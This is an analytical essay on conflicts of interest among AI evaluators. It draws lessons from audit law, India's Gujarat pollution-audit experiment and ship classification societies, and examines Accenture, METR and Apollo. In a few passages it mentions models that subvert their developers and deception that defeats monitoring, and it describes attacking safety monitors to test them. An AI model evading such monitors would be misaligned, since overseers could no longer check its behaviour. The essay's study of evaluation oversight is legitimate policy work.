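The partners who lead and review an audit must step aside after five consecutive years. The firm can stay indefinitely, whereas EU law usually makes large companies change firms after 10 years, or 20 if they put the work out to tender. An audit firm also can't audit a company whose chief executive or senior finance officer worked on that company's audit for the firm during the previous year. This narrow rule would not have stopped Enron's chief accounting officer, who joined from Andersen in 1991 and got the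 top accounting job years later.

A limit on the share of a firm's revenue from any one client would also not have applied to Enron, whose $52 million in fees was well under 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue of about $9 billion. But Enron was a huge client for Andersen's Houston office, and the lead partner's career depended on keeping it. Regulators measuring dependence should look at the people making the judgement as well as the whole firm.

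All five threats have counterparts in AI evaluation. Accenture's Claude business gives it a financial interest in Anthropic's success and a reason to speak well of Claude. Goodfire could end up assessing methods it helped OpenAI's researchers develop. METR's staff embedded at Anthropic will get to know the people whose work they judge. Any evaluator can fear losing its access.

The AI Evaluator Forum's letter includes three rules that an auditor would recognise. Developers should not own or govern an embedded evaluator, the evaluator should have no other significant business with them, and no payment should depend on its findings. Accenture appears to break the rule on other business. METR complies easily because it takes no money from developers, but rules about money do little to protect it from the risk that a developer won't invite it back.

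The audit committee requirement would be the easiest rule for AI companies to copy. If independent directors chose the evaluator and agreed its terms, the managers whose decisions were under review would have less power to replace it. But the developer would still pay the evaluator, and an experiment with pollution auditors in India suggests that it matters who chooses and pays auditors.

### How Section 10A works

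Section 10A was originally a reporting rule. Congress passed it in 1995, and it applied to financial years starting in 1996 or later. It tells an auditor what to do about a client's illegal act, which means any violation of a law or a rule with the force of law:

1. **Suspicion.** The auditor comes across information suggesting that the client has, or may have, done something illegal. It must work out whether this is likely and how it could affect the accounts, including through fines or damages. At this stage it doesn't matter whether the amount is large.
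2. **Management and the audit committee.** As soon as practicable, the auditor tells the appropriate managers. It also makes sure that the audit committee is adequately informed, unless the act is clearly inconsequential.
3. **The board.** The auditor must report its conclusions directly to the board if three things are true. The illegal act has a material effect on the accounts, which roughly means one that would matter to an investor. Senior managers have not taken timely and appropriate action, and the board has not made them. And the auditor reasonably expects this failure to justify either resigning or departing from its standard report.
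4. **The company tells the regulator.** The company has one business day to notify the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, and must give the auditor a copy of the notice.
5. **The auditor tells the regulator.** If no copy arrives in time, the auditor must resign or send its report to the SEC within one more business day. An auditor that resigns has to send the report anyway, by the same deadline.
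6. **Protection from suit.** Nobody can bring a private lawsuit against the auditor over a finding, conclusion or statement in the report it sends to the SEC. If the auditor wilfully fails to send the report, the SEC can fine it.

If the board receives the auditor's report on a Monday, the company must notify the SEC by the end of Tuesday. If the auditor has not received a copy of that notice by then, its own report to the SEC is due on Wednesday.

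The auditor must report if it doesn't receive a copy of the client's notice to the regulator, so it doesn't have to decide at the last moment whether the client deserves exposure. The client also has a good reason to report first, because it can then give its own account. An evaluator's contract could similarly require the developer to notify a named official, and require the evaluator to do so only if it receives no copy of the developer's notice.

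However, the strict deadlines cover only the last two steps. The earlier steps are bound only by "as soon as practicable" and "timely", so a board can spend months on an internal investigation before anyone decides that it has failed to act. That delay may be tolerable when the problem is last year's revenue, but an AI evaluator would need deadlines for the earlier steps too, because a developer could release a model while its managers were still considering a warning about it.

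The protection from suit covers only the reports that Section 10A requires, so an auditor that volunteers an early warning to the SEC can't rely on it. It also doesn't stop the client from hiring a different auditor the next year.

The SEC (1997) adopted rules to implement the section. The notices and reports go to the SEC's chief accountant and stay non-public, like investigation records, though the SEC can share them with other law enforcement agencies. Investors may therefore keep buying shares while the SEC knows of a serious problem.

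### Why auditors rarely use it

The section has produced an average of about five reports a year over 29 years, according to the SEC's *Supporting Statement for the Paperwork Reduction Act Information Collection Submission* (2025). That is roughly 145 reports in all, although auditors examine thousands of companies every year. The SEC let its formal approval to collect the reports lapse in 2021 because the paperwork law doesn't count fewer than ten reports a year as a collection of information.

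*Securities Exchange Act* (2003), by Congress's audit office, the GAO, gives the fullest public account of what happened to the reports. The SEC had received 29 by May 2003. It had brought cases against eight of the companies, was investigating ten more, and had closed the other 11 without formal action, sometimes because the company had fixed the problem and sometimes because little of the company remained. SEC officials said they investigated every report. Few warnings to a regulator get that much attention, and the small number of reports probably helps.

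The accounting profession's main American body told GAO that the number is low because most companies deal with an illegal act once the auditor points it out, so the later steps are never needed. The SEC similarly says that the section gives auditors leverage over managers, and Compliance Week, a trade publication, called it a "quiet but powerful force". This explanation flatters auditors, but it is consistent with the low number, since an effective threat of reporting would result in few reports.

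Auditors who looked away would also produce few reports. By May 2003, the SEC had brought seven cases against auditors for failing to make a report they owed, about one for every four reports it had received. Its enforcement staff handled roughly 600 cases in the previous financial year, of which nearly 140 (about 23%) involved accounting or auditing. Over the preceding three and a half years, they had received 23 reports under Section 10A. The gap shows that the SEC learned of most accounting problems in other ways. It doesn't prove that auditors were hiding things, because many of those 140 cases may have involved frauds that the auditor never detected.

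The conditions in the third step also give a reluctant auditor several ways to avoid reporting. It can decide that the effect on the accounts is immaterial, that the managers' response is good enough, or that its standard report needs no change. Each is a matter of judgement, and the firm could lose the client if it reports. Section 10A was already law while Andersen audited Enron, but it did not bring the problems in Enron's accounts to light. Andersen knew about the duty. In October 2001, weeks before the bankruptcy, one of its lawyers wrote that she would consult colleagues on whether the firm should do more to protect itself under the section.

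Section 10A probably strengthens honest auditors but does little about captured ones. It's impossible to tell from public figures how often it works as a threat, because nobody counts the cases that end with the board. A version for AI evaluators could easily fix this by having each evaluator tell a regulator once a year how many findings it had taken to managers, to the board and to the state, without describing any of them. An evaluator that had worked inside a large developer for a year and reported no findings at any of the three levels would deserve a closer look.

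### British bank auditors and skilled persons

British banking law gives auditors a lower threshold for reporting. Under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 and regulations made in 2001, a bank's auditor must tell the regulator if it reasonably believes that the bank has or may have broken a regulatory requirement in a way that may be materially significant to the regulator. It must also report doubts about whether the bank can stay in business. In both cases, the auditor doesn't have to wait for the bank's managers to fail to act before it reports.

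The auditor may also report much more than it is required to. It breaches no duty to the bank, including confidentiality, if it informs the regulator in good faith and reasonably believes that the information is relevant to the regulator's work. Unlike the American rule, this protects an auditor that is worried but not yet certain.

Britain's Banking Act 1987 allowed but did not require auditors to talk to the Bank of England, which then supervised banks. After regulators closed the Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI) in July 1991 over an enormous fraud, the official inquiry recommended turning the permission into a duty, and the government did so in 1994. A duty spares auditors from having to explain to an angry client why they chose to speak. The same reasoning applies to AI evaluators, whom California allows but does not require to report incidents.

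A legal duty to report doesn't guarantee that auditors and regulators will talk to each other. The duty was in force throughout the years before the financial crisis, but in 2011 a House of Lords committee found that bank auditors and regulators had met too rarely in that period, which it called a "dereliction of duty" by both. Regular meetings might do more than the statute, because an auditor can mention a vague worry in a meeting that it would never put in a formal report.

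Under section 166 of the 2000 Act, British regulators can also order a report on a financial firm from a "skilled person", usually an accounting, law or consulting firm. The regulator sets the scope and either approves the financial firm's choice of skilled person or appoints one itself. The financial firm pays in both cases, and the regulator gets the report. When the financial firm hires the skilled person, the contract must waive any confidentiality that would stop the skilled person from talking to the regulator.

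| Arrangement | Who chooses the reviewer? | Who pays? | When does the regulator hear? |
|---|---|---|---|
| American auditor under Section 10A | The company's audit committee | The company | After the company has failed to correct a material illegal act |
| British bank auditor | The bank | The bank | When the auditor reasonably believes a matter may be significant to the regulator |
| British skilled person | The regulator, or the firm with its approval | The firm under review | Always, because the report is for the regulator |

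In a skilled person review, the firm pays for the work but the regulator controls it, so no public money is needed. This seems the most useful model here for AI. A regulator that doubted a developer's safety claim could set the question, approve an evaluator and require the developer to pay. The EU's AI Office can already appoint experts to evaluate a model. The American centre and UK AISI have no comparable power over a developer that refuses to be evaluated.

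The public may still learn little. In 2014 the Financial Conduct Authority, one of Britain's two main financial regulators, commissioned a skilled person review of how the Royal Bank of Scotland had treated struggling small businesses. It received the final report in 2016 but did not publish it, citing legal limits on disclosure. A parliamentary committee published the report in February 2018, after a leak. Skilled persons also want to be hired again, so they may learn to please the regulator as ordinary auditors learn to please their clients.

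### What *Frontier AI Auditing* takes from these rules

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed plan for applying such rules to AI. It defines an audit as a rigorous outside check of a developer's safety and security claims, and of its systems and practices against relevant standards, using deep access to non-public information. Contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so some likely auditors helped write the rules proposed for them.

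Many of the proposals follow financial auditing closely. The lead auditor should hold no shares in the developer, and staff who move between developers and auditors should observe a cooling-off period. Audit firms should keep consulting separate from auditing, and a public register should list conflicts of interest. If a developer withholds information without good reason, the auditor should draw an adverse conclusion, as a financial auditor does. Standard contract terms would make it harder for developers to shop around for a lenient auditor.

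The plan departs from financial practice where the AI industry is too small to follow it. Financial rules often treat 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees as the point where one client threatens its independence. An evaluator with equal fees from every client would need at least seven clients to stay below 15% and eleven to stay below 10%. There aren't that many leading developers, so Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher limit, or that evaluators could take on other kinds of client. They would also let recent employees of a developer work on narrow technical questions under a lead auditor who has no recent ties to it. This compromise is sensible if the lead auditor understands the work well enough to challenge it.

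Brundage and colleagues cite Enron as a warning about auditors that get most of their revenue from a few large clients. That describes the Houston office of Enron's auditor, Andersen, fairly well, but not the whole firm. They are more persuasive in arguing that an auditor may expect future work or access to depend on favourable findings, even when its fee doesn't. They wanted progress on other ways of paying auditors by the end of 2026. Anthropic's decision to pay Accenture directly suggests progress has been slow.

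They also propose four levels of assurance, so that readers know how much an audit can show:

| Level | What the auditor relies on | What it could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Largely the developer's own statements, over a few weeks | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Mostly direct evidence, over several months | Undisclosed training runs and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
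| 3, high | Full information and continuous monitoring, over several years | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Records and hardware checks that hold up even if the developer cheats | New methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues count METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report among the first audits at the lowest level, and say that the top two levels are not yet feasible. They call the cost estimates very uncertain. Still, Enron paid $25 million for its audit in 2000, so even the most expensive AI audit they describe looks cheap for companies seeking trillion-dollar valuations.

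The plan would require less reporting than Section 10A does. The developer's board and relevant executives would get the full audit report, and regulators would get it in some cases. The public would get a summary, with the auditor's statement that the summary is fair. At the third level, an oversight body would receive unredacted reports. But nobody can yet carry out an audit at that level, so for now a regulator's access would depend on the law or the contract.

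### Where the comparison with auditing fails

In September 2026, developers mostly promised access, and Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asked how anyone could make sure that the results would be useful. Financial auditing has a painful example of access without good evidence. In June 2020, the German payments company Wirecard admitted that €1.9 billion on its balance sheet probably did not exist. EY had audited the company for about a decade. According to the Financial Times, EY had for several years relied on documents from Wirecard and a trustee instead of asking the bank that supposedly held much of the money. Those documents were weak evidence that the cash existed.

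An embedded evaluator could make the same mistake. It might read every internal message about a safety monitor and interview the engineers who built it, and still not know whether the monitor works. To find out, it would have to attack the monitor and count how many attacks got through, and someone would have to decide how many are acceptable.

AI evaluators lack the settled rules that accountants have for that last kind of decision. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that no universally accepted or sufficiently detailed criteria exist for auditing frontier AI. This matters for a reporting duty, since Section 10A works only because an auditor can compare what it sees with a law and an accounting standard. A commenter told NTIA, an American agency that advises the president on technology policy, for a 2024 report that AI audits should stay as close as possible to yes-or-no questions if auditors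 could be liable for false assurance. Yes-or-no answers are easier to defend in court, but such audits would leave out much of what people want to know about a model.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) doubts that evaluators should be auditing yet. Cotra, who worked on METR's Hugging Face investigation, argues that developers' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to verify, and that there is no settled method for measuring the risk. Cotra therefore thinks evaluators should act more like scientists, producing new evidence and publishing as much of it as they can. Other researchers could then judge the evidence and notice which evaluators were too friendly to the developer.

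Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), published five days later, takes the opposite approach by designing evaluations to verify or falsify developers' safety claims. This would push developers to make claims precise enough to test. Cotra's objection is stronger for now, because an evaluator that checks only what a developer has claimed will miss the dangers the developer left out. But a reporting duty needs a definite trigger, and "the evidence looks worrying" is too vague for a rule with penalties. A reporting duty could apply to specific claims now, while the broader research went ahead without one.

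The false safety claim fits Section 10A best of the four kinds of finding. It resembles a false entry in the accounts, and California already prohibits materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A weak safeguard fits less well, since having one isn't usually illegal. A dangerous capability hardly fits, because the developer may have broken no law and may have nothing to correct. An evaluator following the American steps would then never get as far as reporting to the regulator. The British test, whether the matter may be significant to the regulator, would suit weak safeguards and dangerous capabilities much better.

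AI also has no licensing body, so anyone can set up as an evaluator without the risk of being barred from the work. Firms that audit American public companies must register with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the Sarbanes-Oxley Act created. The Congressional Research Service's *Securities Law* describes the board as a nonprofit corporation outside the government, overseen by the SEC. The board inspects firms' work and can bar them from auditing public companies. Brundage and colleagues want a similar board for AI, along with an accreditation programme. To reduce the risk of capture, several governments would appoint the board's members, many of them from outside both AI and auditing.

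Such a body may take years to build. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* points out that other assurance professions developed over decades, usually in response to crises. Huo (2026) reported for NPR, in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, that both the science and the independence of AI evaluation remain in question. Developers could act sooner by accepting only evaluators that meet a published standard, though they would still decide who qualifies.

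The shortage of qualified evaluators makes all these rules harder to enforce. A developer can't easily replace its evaluator every few years when only a handful of organisations can do the work, and a strict cooling-off rule would exclude many of the people who know how frontier models are built. The shortage also makes evaluators hard to punish. After Andersen collapsed in 2002, four large audit firms remained, and regulators have since had to consider what would happen to thousands of clients if another one failed. If METR lost its accreditation, Anthropic and OpenAI would both lose one of their most experienced outside critics, and neither could quickly replace it.

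## How payment and appointment affect what inspectors report

Most inspectors are easier to replace than METR, and the company they inspect usually chooses and pays them. Governments like this arrangement because it gives them inspections at almost no public cost. But it lets the company influence what the inspector reports, and over time this can lead to capture.

### How an inspector comes to serve the inspected party

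A company that chooses its own inspector can look for a lenient one. Lenient inspectors then win clients from strict ones, and after some years they may carry out most inspections, even if nobody has ever changed a report. Paying the fee adds to the company's influence, because it can offer more work to an inspector it likes.

An AI evaluator that takes no money from a developer still needs the developer's permission to test an unreleased model, and a developer that dislikes a report can decide not to invite the evaluator back. Developers also usually pay better than nonprofits, so an evaluator's employee who hopes to work for a developer someday has a reason not to anger it. Inspectors who share friends or offices with the people they inspect may find it hard to believe that those people have been careless, or awkward to say so in writing.

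A government that sponsors an evaluator can influence it in the same ways:

| Source of influence | How a developer can use it | How a government can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Choice and payment | Hires the evaluator and decides whether to hire it again | Awards contracts and grants and decides whether to renew them |
| Access | Ends the evaluator's use of its models and offices | Withdraws security clearances or stops sharing secret information |
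| Jobs | Recruits the evaluator's staff | Recruits them for its own institute |
| Social ties | Its staff are the evaluators' friends, partners and former colleagues | Its officials meet the evaluators regularly and come to rely on them |

Payment and appointment can bias reports toward either reassurance or alarm. Officials who want their AI industry to grow may prefer reassuring results, which is what critics of the White House's control over CAISI fear. A safety institute that has to justify its budget may prefer alarming results, as may donors who give because they fear an AI catastrophe.

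An evaluator sponsored by both a developer and a government can still be biased. The two sponsors will sometimes want opposite things, and the evaluator can then seek support from one against the other. But if the government has bought a model that the developer wants to keep selling, both may prefer to hear little about its flaws.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on who should choose and pay inspectors comes from factory audits. Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hires a private auditor, whose team visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures pollution and reports to the plant and the state regulator.

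Auditors, plants and officials all agreed that the reports were unreliable, despite several safeguards. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off an auditor for a false report, and no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while doing one properly at a textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the readings.

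Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the regulator's help. Their sample was 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile plants. They randomly placed 233 in a new system for 2009 and 2010 and left 240 in the old one. The new system changed four things at once:

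1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. The auditor received a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central pool instead of a fee from the plant.
3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The auditors knew about these back-checks but not when they would happen.
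4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The more accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also checked a sample of plants in the old system, without warning their auditors that this might happen. The researchers could then compare the auditors' readings with independent ones under both systems:

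| Measure | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings of airborne particles just under the legal limit (75% to 100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
| Independent readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants that auditors falsely put within the limit | 29% | About 5% |
| Average under-reporting, in standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary) | 0.30 | 0.09 |

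Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants were within the limit for airborne particles, while independent readings showed that 59% were over it. The auditors mostly reported numbers a little below the limit, which would attract less attention than very low ones. The new system greatly reduced this practice but didn't end it.

In the second year, 15 firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more violations at the plants where the researchers had placed them, so better auditors joining the new system can't explain the improvement. This is encouraging because Max Bazerman and others had argued that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial once they are deeply involved with a client. Here, different incentives changed what the same firms reported, whatever their involvement with the plants.

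About six months after the last audits, plants in the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and almost all of the reduction was in water pollution. That figure depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the old system, and capping the most extreme 1% of readings shrinks it to 0.11. The share of readings within the limit barely changed, because only the worst polluters cleaned up. They had the most to fear from an honest report, since the regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than one and a half times.

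### Which part of the Gujarat reform worked

Every plant in the new system got all the changes, and the sample was too small to test each one separately. Duflo and colleagues therefore can't say how much of the improvement came from random assignment, the central pool, the back-checks or the accuracy bonus.

There is some evidence, though weaker, about two parts of the new system, the accuracy bonus and the back-checks. When the bonus began, reported pollution at plants in the new system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants, after falling through the first year. The bonus probably caused this, but every auditor in the new system became eligible at the same time, so something else that changed that year could have contributed. Auditors also seem to have become more accurate at plants in the old system after they had recently been back-checked there, which suggests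 that the risk of a check matters by itself.

No comparable evidence isolates the effect of paying inspectors from a central pool, although Anthropic says it would prefer pooled funding for AI evaluators. The pool in Gujarat also came from research funds, so the experiment didn't test whether the plants would have paid a levy.

Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of the reform depend on one another. If a central pool pays the auditor but the plant still chooses it, the plant can keep looking for a lenient one. An assigned auditor can't afford to do the work if the fee is too small, and if the fee is larger but there are no back-checks, the auditor can skimp on the work and keep the extra money. Their argument is persuasive but untested. The researchers could rule out one simpler explanation, that extra income made auditors honest, because the same firms kept misreporting at plants under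 the old system.

The researchers estimated the cost at about $1,300 per plant and the benefits, very tentatively, at $7,300. They also warned that the people doing the back-checks might start colluding with the auditors over a longer period.

AI evaluations differ from Gujarat's factory audits in two ways. An inspector can expose a false reading of a smokestack's dust emissions by taking a second one, but many judgements about AI risk have no such measurement to check them against. Gujarat's regulator also punished heavy polluters, and the plants couldn't legally avoid an audit. American developers can mostly refuse an evaluation and often face no penalty for a bad result, so more honest reports might change their behaviour less.

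### Ship inspectors who serve owners and states

Ship classification societies worked for both private clients and governments long before AI evaluators did. They began in eighteenth-century London as a service to insurers, who wanted to know which ships were sound. Today a society writes technical rules for hulls and machinery, and shipowners choose and pay a society to survey their ships against its rules and issue the certificate they need to get insurance.

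The country where a ship is registered, called its flag state, must also certify that the ship complies with international treaties on safety and pollution. Many flag states delegate this work to the classification societies, so the same surveyor may inspect a ship for its owner and for a government during one visit. This is efficient, and small countries could hardly afford their own inspectors in ports worldwide. But flag states earn fees from the ships they register, and owners can move their ships to another flag, so a flag state may have a financial reason to tolerate a lenient inspector.

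On 12 December 1999, the *Erika*, a tanker built in 1975 and registered in Malta, broke in two off Brittany and spilled about 20,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil. Corrosion had weakened its structure. RINA, an Italian classification society, had surveyed the ship the month before and let it stay in service. RINA had taken over the *Erika* from another society, Bureau Veritas, in 1998. In 2008 a Paris court convicted RINA, the oil company Total, and the ship's owner and manager of causing pollution. RINA claimed immunity because it had certified the ship for Malta, but the French courts held that it had given up any immunity by taking part in the proceedings.

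The EU tightened its rules on classification societies in 2001 and again in 2009. Societies and their surveyors may not work for owners with whom they have business, personal or family links, and a society may not depend substantially on one company for revenue. When a ship changes societies, the old society must hand over its records, and the new one may not issue its own certificates until overdue surveys and repairs are complete. The European Commission can fine a society up to 5% of its turnover, and a flag state that has to pay damages because of a society's gross negligence can recover the money from the society.

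EU countries also strengthened inspections of foreign ships in their ports. These work like Gujarat's back-checks, because neither the owner nor the flag state chooses the inspector. European port authorities publish ships' inspection results by classification society, which makes a lenient society easier to spot. Large tanker spills became much rarer over the next two decades, but governments were also phasing out single-hull tankers, so better inspection doesn't explain the whole decline.

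RINA's immunity came up again after the *Al-Salam Boccaccio 98*, a ferry registered in Panama, sank in the Red Sea in February 2006 and more than 1,000 people died. Survivors and relatives sued RINA in Genoa over its surveys of the ship. RINA replied that it had acted for Panama and so shared Panama's immunity from foreign courts.

In *LG v Rina*, on 7 May 2020, the EU's Court of Justice held that acting for a state is not enough to give a classification society immunity. RINA had a commercial contract with the shipowner and had checked the ship against rules that others had made. The Italian court could therefore hear the victims' case unless it found that RINA had exercised public powers. The ruling did not decide whether RINA had done anything wrong.

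By then, more than 14 years had passed since the sinking, and much of the argument had been about whom RINA was working for. The owner had paid RINA as a private contractor, but RINA answered the victims as though it were part of a state. After an accident, an owner can point to RINA's certificates, and a flag state can reply that it relied on experts.

An AI evaluator could cause the same confusion. Suppose it tests a model under a contract with the developer, gives the results to a government that also funds it, and misses a serious flaw. The developer could say that outsiders had approved the model, officials could say that they had relied on the evaluator, and the evaluator might claim whatever legal protection its government work provides. *LG v Rina* is helpful here because the court considered what the inspector did and on what terms, rather than whose name was on the certificate.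 However, the ruling binds only courts in the EU, and some American contractors have a defence based on their work for the government.

### Accenture and Anthropic

Like a classification society, Accenture is chosen and paid by the company it inspects. The two companies also do a lot of other business together. In December 2025, Anthropic announced that it and Accenture were forming the Accenture Anthropic Business Group, a practice built around Claude. Stanciuc reports that Accenture is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

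Anthropic says it is paying Accenture directly because the pooled or government funding it would prefer doesn't exist yet. In the same announcement, it presents Accenture's commercial experience as an advantage, because a firm that knows how businesses use AI can apply that knowledge in its tests. It also says that evaluators make its accountability easier to verify without reducing it. These points are reasonable, but they don't explain why the evaluator had to be such a close business partner, when Anthropic could have paid a firm that doesn't sell services built on Claude.

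The amount of money may matter less than who in Accenture depends on it. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. Even if all of Anthropic's billion went to Accenture, that would be about $200 million a year, or 0.3% of Accenture's annual revenue of nearly $70 billion. Accenture as a whole can easily afford to lose that, but the people running its Claude practice might depend on it, as Andersen's Houston office depended on Enron.

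In October, Anthropic set out its own test of independence, which says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture as a whole probably passes the financial part. But any embedded evaluator depends on its host operationally, because it can't work without the host's systems and permission.

### METR's funding and social ties

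METR avoids the payment problem by taking no money from developers, but critics say it is too close to them in other ways. In the essay *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers with a flat no. Some of Gyges's complaints are stronger than others.

The most serious criticism concerns social ties. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some lab staff. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit. The EU's ban on personal and family links between surveyors and shipowners, if applied to AI evaluators, would probably also exclude some METR staff from some assignments, but it wouldn't exclude the whole organisation unless its managers had such ties.

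Gyges also objects that METR accepts free use of developers' models, which is worth a lot of money. This objection is weaker, because an evaluator has to use a model to test it, and Gyges doesn't suggest that METR would resell the access. But free access is a real benefit when METR uses it for research it would otherwise have to pay for.

The complaint about grants, which concerns the large grantmaker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), is weaker still. According to Gyges, Coefficient Giving's main funders are investors in Anthropic, and its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei. Gyges thinks METR has mostly cut its ties with the grantmaker, but reports that METR received $10 million from a programme that Coefficient Giving had funded at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Gyges suspects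 that everyone understood the money would end up at METR, but admits to having no proof. Even without such an understanding, an evaluator of Anthropic should avoid relying on donors whose wealth depends partly on Anthropic's success.

METR has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands and can end METR's access. According to EconoTimes, six METR employees, about 17% of its staff, work in Anthropic's offices. That share exceeds the 15% limit that financial auditors often apply to one client's fees. Staff time isn't the same as income, but METR would have to find other work for those six people if Anthropic sent them away.

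METR points out that it takes no lab funding. In an older statement, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it also said it had never meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight. It described its priority as the science of evaluation and its early work on GPT-4 and Claude as an informal pilot. This answers the charge that METR passed itself off as a regulator, but it is a weaker defence now that METR has accepted an embedded role that Dario Amodei compared to bank supervision.

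METR's published work is better evidence of its independence. In November, METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic about the company's early warning threshold and told readers how heavily Anthropic had redacted its evidence. A fully captured evaluator is unlikely to have done either. But METR has admitted that its need for good relations with developers affected its judgement calls in the Hugging Face report. This suggests that METR is honest but under pressure, and that Gyges's flat "no" goes too far.

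### The attacks over effective altruism

Other critics think METR's ties make it too alarmist. Curi reports that some people at METR have been criticized for their links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many of its members worry about an AI catastrophe. Some White House officials and AI executives also consider existing evaluators too close to the top companies.

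The critics point to one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in, who is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who later joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. They also cite an Anthropic employee who left to work at METR. METR replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. That rules out a conflict from the board seat during the investigation, unless he was already discussing it with OpenAI. AI companies and safety officials add that the research community has always been small, and that people from the labs know best how to test models.

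Being too friendly to developers and being too eager to find danger are opposite faults, but critics can cite the same finding as evidence of either. For example, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, a conclusion that an alarmist would avoid but a friend of the company would like. Critics who judge an evaluator by its conclusions will therefore usually find the bias they expect. They would learn more by repeating some of its tests.

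### Apollo's monitoring product

Apollo Research evaluates AI companies and also sells a tool for monitoring AI agents that those companies might buy. Part of its work at OpenAI is assessing whether anyone could detect a model that was subverting its developer, which is close to the problem monitoring tools address. A worrying report could create demand for Apollo's tool, while a harsh one could lose Apollo a large customer. If OpenAI used the tool, Apollo would be judging its own product, which the rules for financial auditors are designed to prevent.

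Apollo's status as a public benefit corporation partly addresses this conflict, because its directors can put its public purpose ahead of a sale. But outsiders can't easily tell whether they have done so. Apollo could reassure readers by stating in each report whether the developer buys anything else from it, and by leaving its own product out of its recommendations.

### What the remedies cost and what they leave unsolved

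A rough calculation suggests money isn't the main obstacle to reform. If six developers each had three evaluations a year, the frequency the Massachusetts bill would require, the total would be $18 million a year at $1 million per evaluation. Repeating a fifth of the work would add about $3.6 million. Anthropic alone plans to invest an average of at least $200 million a year in evaluation capacity.

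| Remedy | Main cost | What it improves | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled fund | About $18 million a year in this example | A developer can't reward a kind report with a larger fee | Access, jobs and social ties; influence of whoever runs the fund |
| Random assignment | Time for each new evaluator to learn the developer's systems | A developer can't shop for a lenient evaluator | Too few qualified evaluators; developers' freedom to refuse |
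| Assignment by a government | The same, plus officials who understand the field | The same | The government's own interests |
| Several evaluators at once | Another fee and more risk of leaks for each one | One evaluator can expose another's silence | Shared funders and friends |
| Back-checks | About $3.6 million a year in this example | Careless or false test results become risky | Judgements that nobody can measure; capture of the checkers |

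A pooled fund would not remove METR's ties to developers. METR already works without their money, but it still needs their permission, and its staff have friends at the companies. A fund would do more to make Accenture independent, provided that Anthropic no longer chose the firm. Developers could also threaten to leave a voluntary fund after a bad report, so the fund should collect several years' money in advance.

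Random assignment worked in Gujarat with more than 30 audit firms. In AI, a lottery among three or four qualified evaluators would change little, and for biological risks there may be only one suitable candidate. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business, as AI evaluators certainly would. Bringing in more firms would help, but many have ties of their own. Booz Allen, which Curi mentions as an evaluator of AI systems, is a defence contractor and would find it hard to embarrass the government.

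State assignment seems unlikely in the United States for now, since the White House wants the industry to police itself. State assignment would also let officials pick a convenient evaluator, as flag states can with ship inspectors. A panel with members from several governments would make that harder for any one government, but it would be slower to set up.

Having several evaluators helps only if they work on the same developer at the same time. Classification societies compete for shipowners, which can make a lenient one easier to find. By contrast, Anthropic is working with METR, SecureBio and Accenture together and is in early talks with Hugging Face. The benefit also depends on how independent the evaluators are of one another. Suppose each of three evaluators has a 30% chance of playing down a serious finding. If those chances are independent, all three will do so about 3% of the time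 (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). If all three are protecting the same relationship, the figure could be close to 30%.

Rivals would be more independent, and Elon Musk has suggested that American and Chinese labs review each other's models. But although a rival wouldn't want to flatter the developer, it would have an incentive to exaggerate flaws and learn trade secrets. Hugging Face has a milder conflict of interest because it hosts many openly available models that compete with Claude.

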